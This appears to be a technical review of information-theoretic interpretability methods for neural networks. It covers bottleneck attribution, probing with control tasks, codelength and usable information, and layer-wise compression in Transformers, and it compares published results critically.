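Schulz and colleagues compared their bottleneck method with ten others on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test measured what fraction of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object. The bottleneck scored 0.620 on ResNet-50 and 0.593 on VGG-16, in both cases 0.152 above the best alternative. In another test, they removed image tiles in order of importance, and the bottleneck's lead was much smaller. On ResNet-50 with large tiles, it scored 0.573, while GuidedGrad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.577.

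The box test is the stronger evidence, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method's settings on the tile test but used the settings suggested by the other methods' creators for those methods. They also checked that the heat maps depend on what the network has learned. Randomising the final layer's weights changed the bottleneck's maps substantially, while the maps from two of the competing methods stayed similar even after much of the network was randomised.

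They also trained a second network to predict μ from the hidden states. Once trained, it needs only one pass per image, but it did worse than fitting μ separately for each image. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extended the approach to models that encode images and text together.

### BERT and the degradation test

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE). MNLI has two evaluation sets, one with the same genres as the training data and one with different ones. The researchers compared the bottleneck with integrated gradients and with LIME, which deletes random words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

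Their degradation test works as follows:

1. Score every token with the attribution method.
2. Sort the tokens from highest to lowest score.
3. Remove the top *k* tokens from the text.
4. Run the original model, without any bottleneck, on what is left and record the probability of the target class.
5. Remove more tokens and repeat until none are left.
6. Average the probabilities over all the test examples at each stage.

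A good method should make the probability fall quickly. These are the average falls after removing the top 11 per cent of tokens:

| Dataset | Random order | LIME | Integrated gradients | Bottleneck attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | **0.229** |
| MNLI, same genres | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | **0.374** |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | **0.367** |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | **0.036** | 0.029 |
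| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | **0.059** |

The bottleneck clearly leads on IMDB and MNLI. On RTE its lead is small and was measured on 277 examples. On AG News it comes behind both LIME and integrated gradients, although the paper's abstract claims that it beats them on four datasets. That claim holds only if the two MNLI sets count separately, and this reading doesn't fit the paper's conclusion, which includes document classification, the AG News task. No method lowered the probability by even 0.04 on AG News, perhaps because many words in a news article reveal its topic.

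The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. Limited GPU memory restricted LIME to 100 samples per text and integrated gradients to ten steps. For a 200-token review, LIME therefore had fewer samples than tokens to score. Explaining 25,000 examples took about 10 hours with the bottleneck, 13 with LIME and 2 with integrated gradients, so a fairer comparison might have let integrated gradients run longer.

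Jiang and colleagues also ran the test at all 12 layers on 1,000 IMDB examples. Layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best scores, and the main experiments mostly used layer 9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layers 8 and 9 contain information especially useful for the prediction, and cite earlier work in which stopping BERT at those layers did little harm. That is plausible, but the scores measure how well the method ranks positions at each layer, not how much information the layer contains.

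### The trouble with deleting words

The main objection to degradation tests is that they create unnatural inputs. Removing "not" and "good" from "The film was not good" leaves the model to classify "The film was", which may be unlike anything in its training data. The prediction may then change because the missing words mattered or because the model handles broken sentences badly.

The random baseline gives some idea of how much deleting words in itself disrupts the model. On MNLI, deleting 11 per cent of tokens at random lowers the probability by 0.106, more than a quarter of the bottleneck's 0.374. Subtracting the baseline does not fully correct for this, because an attribution method might favour uninformative words whose removal is particularly disruptive. Schulz and colleagues raise the same concern about images, where small changes that carry little meaning can disrupt a network.

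They partly remedy this by running the test in both directions. They remove the most important tiles first, then start again and remove the least important first, and measure the area between the two curves. A method does well on the reversed test by finding regions that are sufficient for the prediction, so one that merely finds disruptive tiles gains less from it. The reversed test also suits the bottleneck better, since the bottleneck looks for sufficient information. Jiang and colleagues ran the test in only one direction, removing the most important tokens first. Another remedy is to retrain the model on the degraded inputs, which makes them familiar but takes far more computation and tests a different model.

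The bottleneck has a similar problem, because it feeds the later layers noisy states that did not occur in training. Matching the mean and variance of each entry helps but does not preserve the relationships between entries. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) contrasts this approach with training the network with the bottleneck in place, which lets researchers study the network under its training conditions.

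### Selecting words as a rationale

A bottleneck can also select whole words or sentences, called a rationale, and hide the rest of the text. *Explaining a Black-Box Using Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang et al., 2019) trains a selector to choose a fixed number of words and a second network to reproduce the original model's output from them. Because the selection happens at the input, it is clear which word each score belongs to. But the method can't show how information moves through the original model's layers.

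Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, instead train a classifier that sees only the selected sentences. The selector keeps each sentence with some probability *p*, and the researcher chooses a target rate π. The information cost of one sentence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\pi} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}.$$

With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero for keeping a sentence with probability 0.2 and 1.15 nats for keeping it with probability 0.9. The selector should therefore raise a sentence's probability above 0.2 only if the sentence improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Setting π controls the length of the rationale more directly than setting β does in the noise version.

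The classifier in this design can't use sentences the selector hides, which is a stronger guarantee than a heat map provides. But the selector receives the whole review, and when the two train together, it can learn to encode the label in its choice of sentence. For example, it could keep a sentence containing "the" for positive reviews and one containing "a" for negative reviews, and the classifier could learn to predict the label from that choice. A short rationale with high accuracy is therefore not necessarily a good explanation.

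*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) studies rationales, which here are the words that people marked as important for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates how much information those words provide about the original text and about the label. Researchers can use these estimates to compare explanations, but the estimates do not show whether a particular model used the marked words.

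### Attribution for generated text

A classifier makes one prediction per text, while a generative model makes one for every token it writes. Fitting a separate bottleneck to each token of a 200-token answer would take 20,000 noisy runs at the settings above. Scoring the answer as a whole takes less compute, and much recent work does this by comparing the model's output probabilities with and without part of the prompt.

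The direct approach is to remove parts of the prompt and run the model again. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that uses such experiments to learn which attention heads predict the effect of a removal. It performs as well as approaches that need many removals per example and runs several times faster, though it is not an information measure. It can also trace a final answer back to the model's intermediate reasoning.

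Two metrics are used to evaluate attributions. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the *k* highest-scoring parts. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the summed scores of the remaining parts rank the answer's probabilities after random sets of parts are removed. Sums of separate scores can't predict the effect of removing redundant parts. For example, if either of two sentences is enough to support an answer, removing one has no effect, but removing both has a large effect.

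Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over everything that could have stood in a token's place. For a prompt *p* and response *r*, the score of token *i* is

$$A_i = \ln\frac{P(r\,|\,p)}{\sum_w P(w\,|\,\text{rest of } p)\;P(r\,|\,p \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)}.$$

Suppose that, given the rest of the prompt, a token is "not" with probability 0.3 and "very" with probability 0.7. If the response has probability 0.8 with "not" and 0.1 with "very", its average probability is 0.31, and "not" scores ln(0.8/0.31) = 0.95 nats. The average of this score over texts drawn from the model is the mutual information between the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt.

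The score cannot exceed −ln *P*(token | rest of the prompt), so a token that the other words make 99 per cent certain can score at most 0.01 nats, even if the model relies on it heavily. A negative score means other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one prompt with the headings "Passage" and "Question", the second half of "Passage" scored negatively for a small Llama model, which favoured the ending of "Sentence". After Shilpika and colleagues changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

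The paper compares the score with five other methods on six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and reports that it was better or close in most cases. The comparison used only seven prompts, so this is weak evidence. The method also requires a lot of computation, because every token in the vocabulary needs its own run at every position. A 40-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require two million runs. Restricting the sum to the most probable replacements, which the paper suggests for future work, would make the method much more practical.

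Other methods measure how much the predicted distribution changes. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to find which parts of a retrieved document support a response. This divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, so it never exceeds 1 bit. The method needs no gradients, additional training or surrogate model.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate how strongly each token influences either the whole predicted distribution or the model's uncertainty. In tests that remove tokens, these two scores outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons across six language models.

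*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines attention flow, the curvature of the prediction, and the KL divergence after masking a token. On GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the full method scored 9.78 on a test that perturbs the input according to the attributions, while the KL part alone scored 2.23. With 2,048-token inputs, the full method takes 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples, or 580 with approximations. The paper also reports values up to 5.10 for an alignment score that cannot exceed 1 under the paper's own definition, so the results need independent confirmation.

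## Probing for a property: accuracy, codelength and usable information

A probe can label English parts of speech with more than 96 per cent accuracy from a network whose contextual layers have random weights. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a language model has learned grammar, and since 2019 researchers have looked for better ways to score a probe.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

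The simplest problem with accuracy is uneven labels. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, probed vectors from BERT and fastText for grammatical attributes such as tense and number. In Latin their probe averaged slightly over 65 per cent, but always guessing the most common value would also have scored 65 per cent. Their estimate of the mutual information was close to zero, which better reflects how little the probe improved on guessing.

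A probe can also score well by identifying each word and learning its usual part-of-speech tag, since most English words usually take the same tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", whose embedding a probe could map to "verb" without learning anything about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an LSTM-based model with one layer of fixed word embeddings (layer 0) and two layers that draw on context. A linear probe scored 96.6 per cent on layer 2 and 96.3 per cent on an untrained LSTM that received the same embeddings. Random weights leave the word easy to identify, so a probe can still learn its usual tag.

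### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can memorise words by giving it a task that requires nothing else. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. "Walk" might become an adverb and then stay one in every sentence. No rule of English predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word and can only guess for words missing from its training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are the results for layer 1 of ELMo, in per cent:

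| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large non-linear one was much better at memorising. A much smaller hidden layer reduced this memorising, but dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably do so.

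The large probe's extra capacity also changed its mistakes. It was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found separate signs of a plural and of a proper name and combined them. If so, the probe created a distinction that the layer did not make.

The control task for syntax replaces each word's grammatical parent with an arbitrary choice among the word itself, the first word of the sentence and the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on these arbitrary parents (93.0 per cent) than on the real ones (92.3 per cent).

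Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing layers. Between layers 1 and 2 of ELMo, the linear probe's accuracy falls from 97.2 to 96.6 per cent while its selectivity rises from 26.0 to 31.4. The whole rise comes from a drop in control-task accuracy, from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. Word identity is harder to extract from layer 2, but that doesn't mean layer 2 contains more grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, since a layer can become more selective just by making words harder to identify.

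*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, questioning the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a control task. The objection is sound, because a random tag depends only on the word, and the representation usually identifies the word. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

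A control task is therefore useful only to the extent that it matches the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer when the researchers insert it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

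The paper uses two controls, each for a single task and layer. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recover the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate at that position but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Compared with the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Position alone therefore can't explain their scores. These results concern whether a state helps with an answer, and they give little evidence about where these models store grammar.

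### Simple probes and strong ones

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, because a simple probe has less capacity to learn the task by itself. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues instead advised using the best-performing probe. A probe's expected loss exceeds the true uncertainty about the property by the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's predictions, and a better probe makes this excess smaller. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference, in information terms, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned to predict it.

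A probe's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score from a control function, which keeps only part of the hidden state's information, such as the word without its context. BERT gave more information about the grammatical relation between two words than a fixed vector per word did in all eleven languages tested, but at most 12 per cent more.

Mutual information is usually the same at every layer, so it is the wrong quantity for comparing them. The argument for strong probes is correct about mutual information, but comparing layers requires some limit on the probe.

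*Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against complexity instead of choosing a single complexity limit, and keeps the probes that no other probe beats on both. The plot can show that two layers give equal accuracy with complex probes but very different accuracy with simple ones. The paper summarizes the curve by the area under it (or the volume, with more than two criteria), which requires an upper limit on complexity. The researcher still has to decide how to measure complexity, and accuracy and complexity are still in different units.

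### Codelength

Codelength measures both accuracy and effort in bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. The codelength is the number of bits she needs to send Bob all the labels. If they share a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes 1 bit, and at a probability of 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

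The online code includes this cost without sending any probe weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random seed, the training procedure and the points at which to divide the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without a model, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels.
3. Both train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the new probe to encode the next block.
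5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

Let the blocks end at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t<sub>B</sub>*, and let θ<sub>b</sub> be the probe that they train on the first *t<sub>b</sub>* labels. The total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{b=1}^{B-1}\;\sum_{j=t_b+1}^{t_{b+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_b}(y_j|s_j).$$

A researcher computes the codelength without transmitting anything, by training the probe on growing portions of the data and adding up its losses on the portion that follows each one.

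As an invented example, take 1,000 binary labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Two representations give these losses:

| Labels | Loss, first representation | Bits | Loss, second representation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 (no model) | 100 | 1 (no model) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
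| Total | | **360** | | **450** |

The losses in the last row are the same for both representations, but the second has a codelength 90 bits longer because the probe needs more examples to find the pattern. Voita and Titov also estimate how much of the codelength describes the probe itself by subtracting the fully trained probe's loss over the whole dataset from the total. If that loss is 0.2 bits per label, or 200 bits in all, the probe accounts for 160 bits with the first representation and 250 with the second.

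The variational code pays for the probe directly. Alice sends Bob a probability distribution β over the probe's weights, after they have agreed on a prior distribution α, and the total is

$$L = D(\beta\|\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_j \log_2 p_\theta(y_j|s_j).$$

The first term is the number of bits Alice needs to send the probe, and the second is the number she needs to send the labels once Bob has the probe. A weight takes few bits if it can vary widely without harming the predictions, since Alice can describe it imprecisely. In Voita and Titov's version, training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

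They tested both codes on ELMo with about 950,000 part-of-speech labels, using Hewitt and Liang's random tags as the control. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
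| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and random tags, while the codelength differs more than fivefold. Encoding the real tags takes about 0.1 bits per tag, compared with 5.5 bits without a model. The variational code gives the same ranking. At layer 1, it reduced the probe's input and two hidden layers from 1,024, 1,000 and 1,000 units to 664, 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 824, 272 and 260 for the random ones.

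Layer 0 has one fixed vector per word, which is enough to determine a word's random tag but not always its real one. Accuracy is therefore correctly higher for the random tags, although Voita and Titov regard this as the wrong answer. Codelength measures how much Bob must learn. He has more to learn with random tags because a large vocabulary needs a separate entry for every word, whereas real tags follow patterns that many words share.

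The stronger argument for codelength is that it is more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.48 to 97.31 per cent), and with another, layer 2 had higher accuracy (97.48 to 97.38). The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for real tags with some of the ten probe settings and for random tags with others, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten.

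Codelength also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and randomised everything above them. At layer 1, accuracy on parts of speech fell from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, while the online codelength rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. (These totals are not comparable with those in the table because the dataset was larger.) For labelling phrases, the codelength nearly doubled, from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits.

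However, small differences between layers can depend on whether the variational or the online code is used. Voita and Titov report that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, but this holds only for the variational code. With the online code, layer 2 is slightly better for named entities and for relations between nouns. On coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code is even longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random one, at 56,800 bits against 54,300.

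Codelengths can also depend on how the data is divided into blocks and how much of it there is. If the blocks in the worked example ended only at 100 and 1,000, and the first trained probe kept its loss on all the remaining labels, the totals would be 640 and 910 bits instead of 360 and 450. With the original blocks, but 100,000 labels and a steady final loss of 0.2 bits per label, they would be 20,160 and 20,250. The difference would still be 90 bits, but that is less than half a per cent of either total. Pimentel and Cotterell object to codelength because it keeps growing with the dataset instead of settling at a value that describes the representation.

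### Usable information

Usable information does settle at a value, because it ignores the cost of learning and considers only the best predictor in a stated family. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family *V* of allowed predictors. Each predictor *f* turns a hidden state *s* into probabilities for the property *Y*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

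$$H_V(Y|S) = \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[s](y)\right].$$

Usable information is the improvement over predicting without the hidden state:

$$I_V(S\to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|S).$$

The family *V* must include predictors that ignore the hidden state, so that usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. In the worked example, if the labels are evenly split and the lowest average loss the probe family can reach is 0.2 bits per label, both representations have 0.8 bits of usable information. They differ only in how many examples the probe needs to reach that loss.

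Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. In the earlier example, each word in "really good", "not bad", "really bad" and "not good" is represented by +1 or −1, and the sentiment is the product *x*₁*x*₂. If one layer outputs the two numbers unchanged, the positive phrases are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer outputs the product, the same kind of probe gets 1 bit. The mutual information with sentiment is 1 bit at both layers. Usable information rises because the second layer does the multiplication, which a linear probe cannot do.

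Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, but an ordinary text classifier can learn almost nothing about the topic from it until someone decrypts it. Usable information also depends on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, a realistic predictor can get the output from the input but not the input from the output.

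Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that, for typical simple families of predictors, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is worse for complex families, because they can overfit the sample. By contrast, estimates from one popular neural estimator of mutual information can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024.

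A measurement of usable information can only be interpreted if we know which family of probes it allows. Linear probes are convenient because their best possible score doesn't change if a layer rescales or linearly mixes its entries in a reversible way. But they will miss a property that the layer encodes non-linearly, even if later layers can extract it.

Researchers can also restrict the probe to a subset of the hidden state's entries to see whether a property is concentrated in a few entries or spread across many. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 entries one at a time would normally require training about 38,400 probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead fit one Gaussian to the hidden states for each value of a property, such as past and present tense. The Gaussian for any subset of entries then follows without further training. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 entries captured a reasonable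 amount of the information about a grammatical attribute. In multilingual BERT, two entries were enough to separate most English past-tense and present-tense verbs.

### What a layer adds to the word itself

Subtracting a baseline from a probe's score can hide the information a researcher wants to find. Suppose a property has 4 bits of entropy, a probe can get 3.6 of them from the word alone, and a layer contains only the other 0.4. Subtracting the word baseline gives the layer a score of −3.2 bits, even though the layer contains all the information about the property that the word lacks.

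Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by letting the probe use both. One probe receives the baseline vector *B* joined to the hidden state, and another receives *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates

$$I_V(S\to Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) - H_V(Y|B,S).$$

In the example, this gives 0.4 bits. An ideal decoder would not need the extra step, because it could already recover the word from the hidden state. A linear probe often can't, so the two calculations give different answers in practice.

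Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline and linear probes as the family. These are some of their results, in bits:

| Property | Subtracting the baseline, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional probing, layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
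| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, half of the decline between the layers disappears. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 2 does worse partly because it makes the word harder to identify. In theory, conditional probing can never give a lower figure than subtracting the baseline, since the probe can ignore *B*. Its lower figure for sentiment, 0.17 bits against 0.18, must therefore be an estimation error, so differences of 0.01 bits are weak evidence.

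The same pattern appeared in RoBERTa's twelve layers. Part-of-speech information seemed to decay towards the top, but the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings lasted into much higher layers. Conditioning on the embeddings shrank the differences between layers for grammatical relations and left the trend unchanged for named entities and sentiment. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the conditional quantity more generally, to measure what one representation offers a predictor beyond what another already provides.

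### Information after a limited number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that the amount of training data, rather than the complexity of the probe, should define how easy a property is to extract. For the learning decoder mentioned earlier, which they call an agent, the Bayesian mutual information after a dataset *d<sub>N</sub>* of *N* labelled examples is

$$I_\theta(S\to Y|d_N) = H_\theta(Y|d_N) - H_\theta(Y|S,d_N).$$

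Each term is the average number of bits needed to encode real data using the agent's predictions, so false beliefs increase it. The result can be negative. Suppose *X* and *Y* are independent, each with four equally likely values, and an agent wrongly believes that they tend to match. Before seeing *X*, it gives each value of *Y* a probability of ¼, for a codelength of 2 bits. After seeing *X*, it gives the matching value a probability of ⅖ and the others ⅕ each, which raises the average codelength to 2.07 bits, so the result is −0.07 bits.

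Under some technical conditions, as *N* grows, the Bayesian measure approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family contains the true distribution, and usable information if it doesn't. It uses the same learning curve as the online code, but gives the curve's height at each point, whereas codelength adds up the losses along it. In the worked example with evenly split labels, the first representation gives 0.4 bits after 100 labels, 0.6 after 200 and 0.8 after 400, and the second gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

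Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for four languages, using 50 dataset sizes ranging from one example to a whole treebank. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made part-of-speech information easier to extract than BERT or RoBERTa did. Random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it, as expected, because both identify the word but only fastText gives similar vectors to similar words.

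The probe did not overfit in this way on fastText's vectors, which gave positive information even when data was scarce. BERT's poor results may be partly due to a shortcut in the calculation. Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set of probe weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones, and averaging would probably have made the probe less confident when it was wrong.

### A probe shaped like part of the model

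The attention-head measurements described earlier are based on the architectural bottleneck principle, which Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2022. It requires a probe to have the same architecture as the component that receives the hidden state. This justifies a linear probe at the top of a network that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but not at layer 3 of a transformer, where the next component is an attention head.

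Their attentional probe therefore has two newly trained matrices, of the same kind and size as those an attention head uses to compute its weights. It gives a weight to every possible link between two words. The probability of a syntax tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of these products for all possible trees. If there were only two possible trees, with products of 0.6 and 0.2, the first would have a probability of 0.75 and take 0.42 bits to encode. Real sentences have too many possible trees to list, but a theorem about graphs gives the sum directly.

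The best layers were in the middle of the network. The 28.0 bits that the probe extracted from BERT are 90 per cent of the estimated total for an English sentence, compared with 89 per cent for ALBERT and 82 per cent for RoBERTa. These percentages may be too high, because the total is a neural network estimate, and such estimates tend to fall short of the true mutual information.

The probe's design affected the result considerably. When Pimentel and colleagues forced its two matrices to be identical, as in a popular earlier design, the best English result fell to 23 bits. Studies with the earlier design may therefore have underestimated how much syntax was available to attention. BERT's own heads match syntax trees poorly, but BERT may still use syntax, because several heads could each use part of the tree. Testing this would require removing the syntactic information and checking whether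 BERT's predictions change.

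## Measuring compression over depth and over training

In a Transformer that predicts the next word, the vector at each word holds less information about that word from layer to layer. If the same network learns to fill in masked words instead, the vector loses information about the word at first, then regains some in the last two layers. A probe for part of speech or syntax can't show this trend, because it covers only one property. Compression studies compare how much information a representation keeps about its input with how much it contains about the output the model has to predict.

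### The information bottleneck and the information plane

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek formalised this comparison in 1999 as the information bottleneck. By their definition, the best representation *S* of an input *X* for predicting an output *Y* minimises

$$I(X;S) - \beta\,I(S;Y).$$

Here β sets the value of information about the output. With a small β, the best representation maps every input to the same point, while a large β favours keeping everything that helps to predict the output. (Bottleneck attribution makes a similar trade-off for a single prediction, but there β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means less information.)

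The information plane plots *I*(*X*;*S*) on the horizontal axis against *I*(*S*;*Y*) on the vertical one. In the earlier four-word example, with sentiment as the output, four possible layers give these points, in bits:

| What the layer outputs | *I*(*X*;*S*) | *I*(*S*;*Y*) | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Its sentiment | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether it is "awful" | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
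| The same value for every word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sentiment layer does best for any β above 1. It lies on the diagonal, where a layer's information about the input equals its information about the output. No layer can lie above the diagonal, because a layer gets all its information about the output from the input. When the input only partly determines the output, the best achievable points form a curve that bends below the diagonal.

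The data-processing inequality implies that a whole layer can't lie to the right of or above the one before it in the plane. But exact mutual information is usually the same at every layer of a noiseless network, so all the layers would share one point. The movement in published plots therefore comes from estimates that treat similar hidden states as identical.

### One architecture, three training tasks

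In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a six-layer Transformer separately for translation, left-to-right language modelling and masked language modelling, using the same architecture, training data and initial weights each time. For translation, they studied only the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence.

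Binning each number separately would not work for vectors of 512 numbers, so they used clusters:

1. Collect a layer's token representations for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords.
2. Divide these vectors into 10,000 clusters with *k*-means, which groups each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
3. Replace every vector with the number of its cluster.
4. Count how often each subword falls into each cluster, and compute the mutual information between the two.

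A cluster that contains only "is" identifies the token completely. One that contains "is" and "was" equally often leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. With 1,000 subwords, the result cannot exceed about 10 bits.

In the left-to-right model, information about the input token fell steadily with depth. It fell much less in the translation encoder, presumably because translation depends on exactly which word is in the input. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

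Exact mutual information measured over whole layers could not recover in this way, but a single token's representation also draws on other positions. Suppose a middle layer represents "was" in "She was here yesterday" only as some form of "to be". A later layer can then use the vector at "yesterday" to help restore the past tense. The recovery may also appear because of the clustering. A middle layer may still distinguish "is" from "was" by differences too small to put them in separate clusters, and a later layer may enlarge those differences without adding information.

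The recovery probably comes more from predicting the output than from retaining the input. In this experiment the words were intact, so the masked model's input word was also the word it had to predict. Voita and colleagues therefore ran another test using only positions where they had replaced the word with a random one. Information about the random word fell with depth, while information about the original word rose. The top layers seem to represent the word the model expects at a position, which is normally the word already there.

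A check without clusters gave very similar results. For 100 word types, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences of each word with 9,000 occurrences of words that had similar embeddings, then counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also examined what replaced the lost information. In the left-to-right model, the vectors first gained information about the syntax of the preceding text, then lost it as information about the following text formed. In the masked model, the influence of surrounding words peaked at the second layer.

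These findings held for two language pairs, several random initialisations, and training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs. They are less certain for rare words because the cluster estimate leaves them out. Frequent words also changed more between layers than rare ones in the translation and left-to-right models, so the curves may overstate how much those models discard about rare words. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) adapted the estimate to bidirectional LSTMs and used a random sample of words as well as the most frequent ones.

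### Token identity in large language models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that the decline is uneven in larger models. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. To identify the input token at each layer, a linear probe transformed the token representation and compared it with the model's table of input embeddings. The probe was most accurate in the early layers and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output.

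In a decoder, information from other positions can explain only some of this recovery. The vector at position *t* in one layer depends on the previous layer's vectors at position *t* and earlier positions. The earlier vectors depend only on the preceding text, *X*<sub><*t*</sub>. For someone who already knows that text, each layer's vector at position *t* is therefore a function of the one below it, and the data-processing inequality applies after all:

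$$I(X_t;S_t^{(l+1)}\,|\,X_{<t}) \le I(X_t;S_t^{(l)}\,|\,X_{<t}).$$

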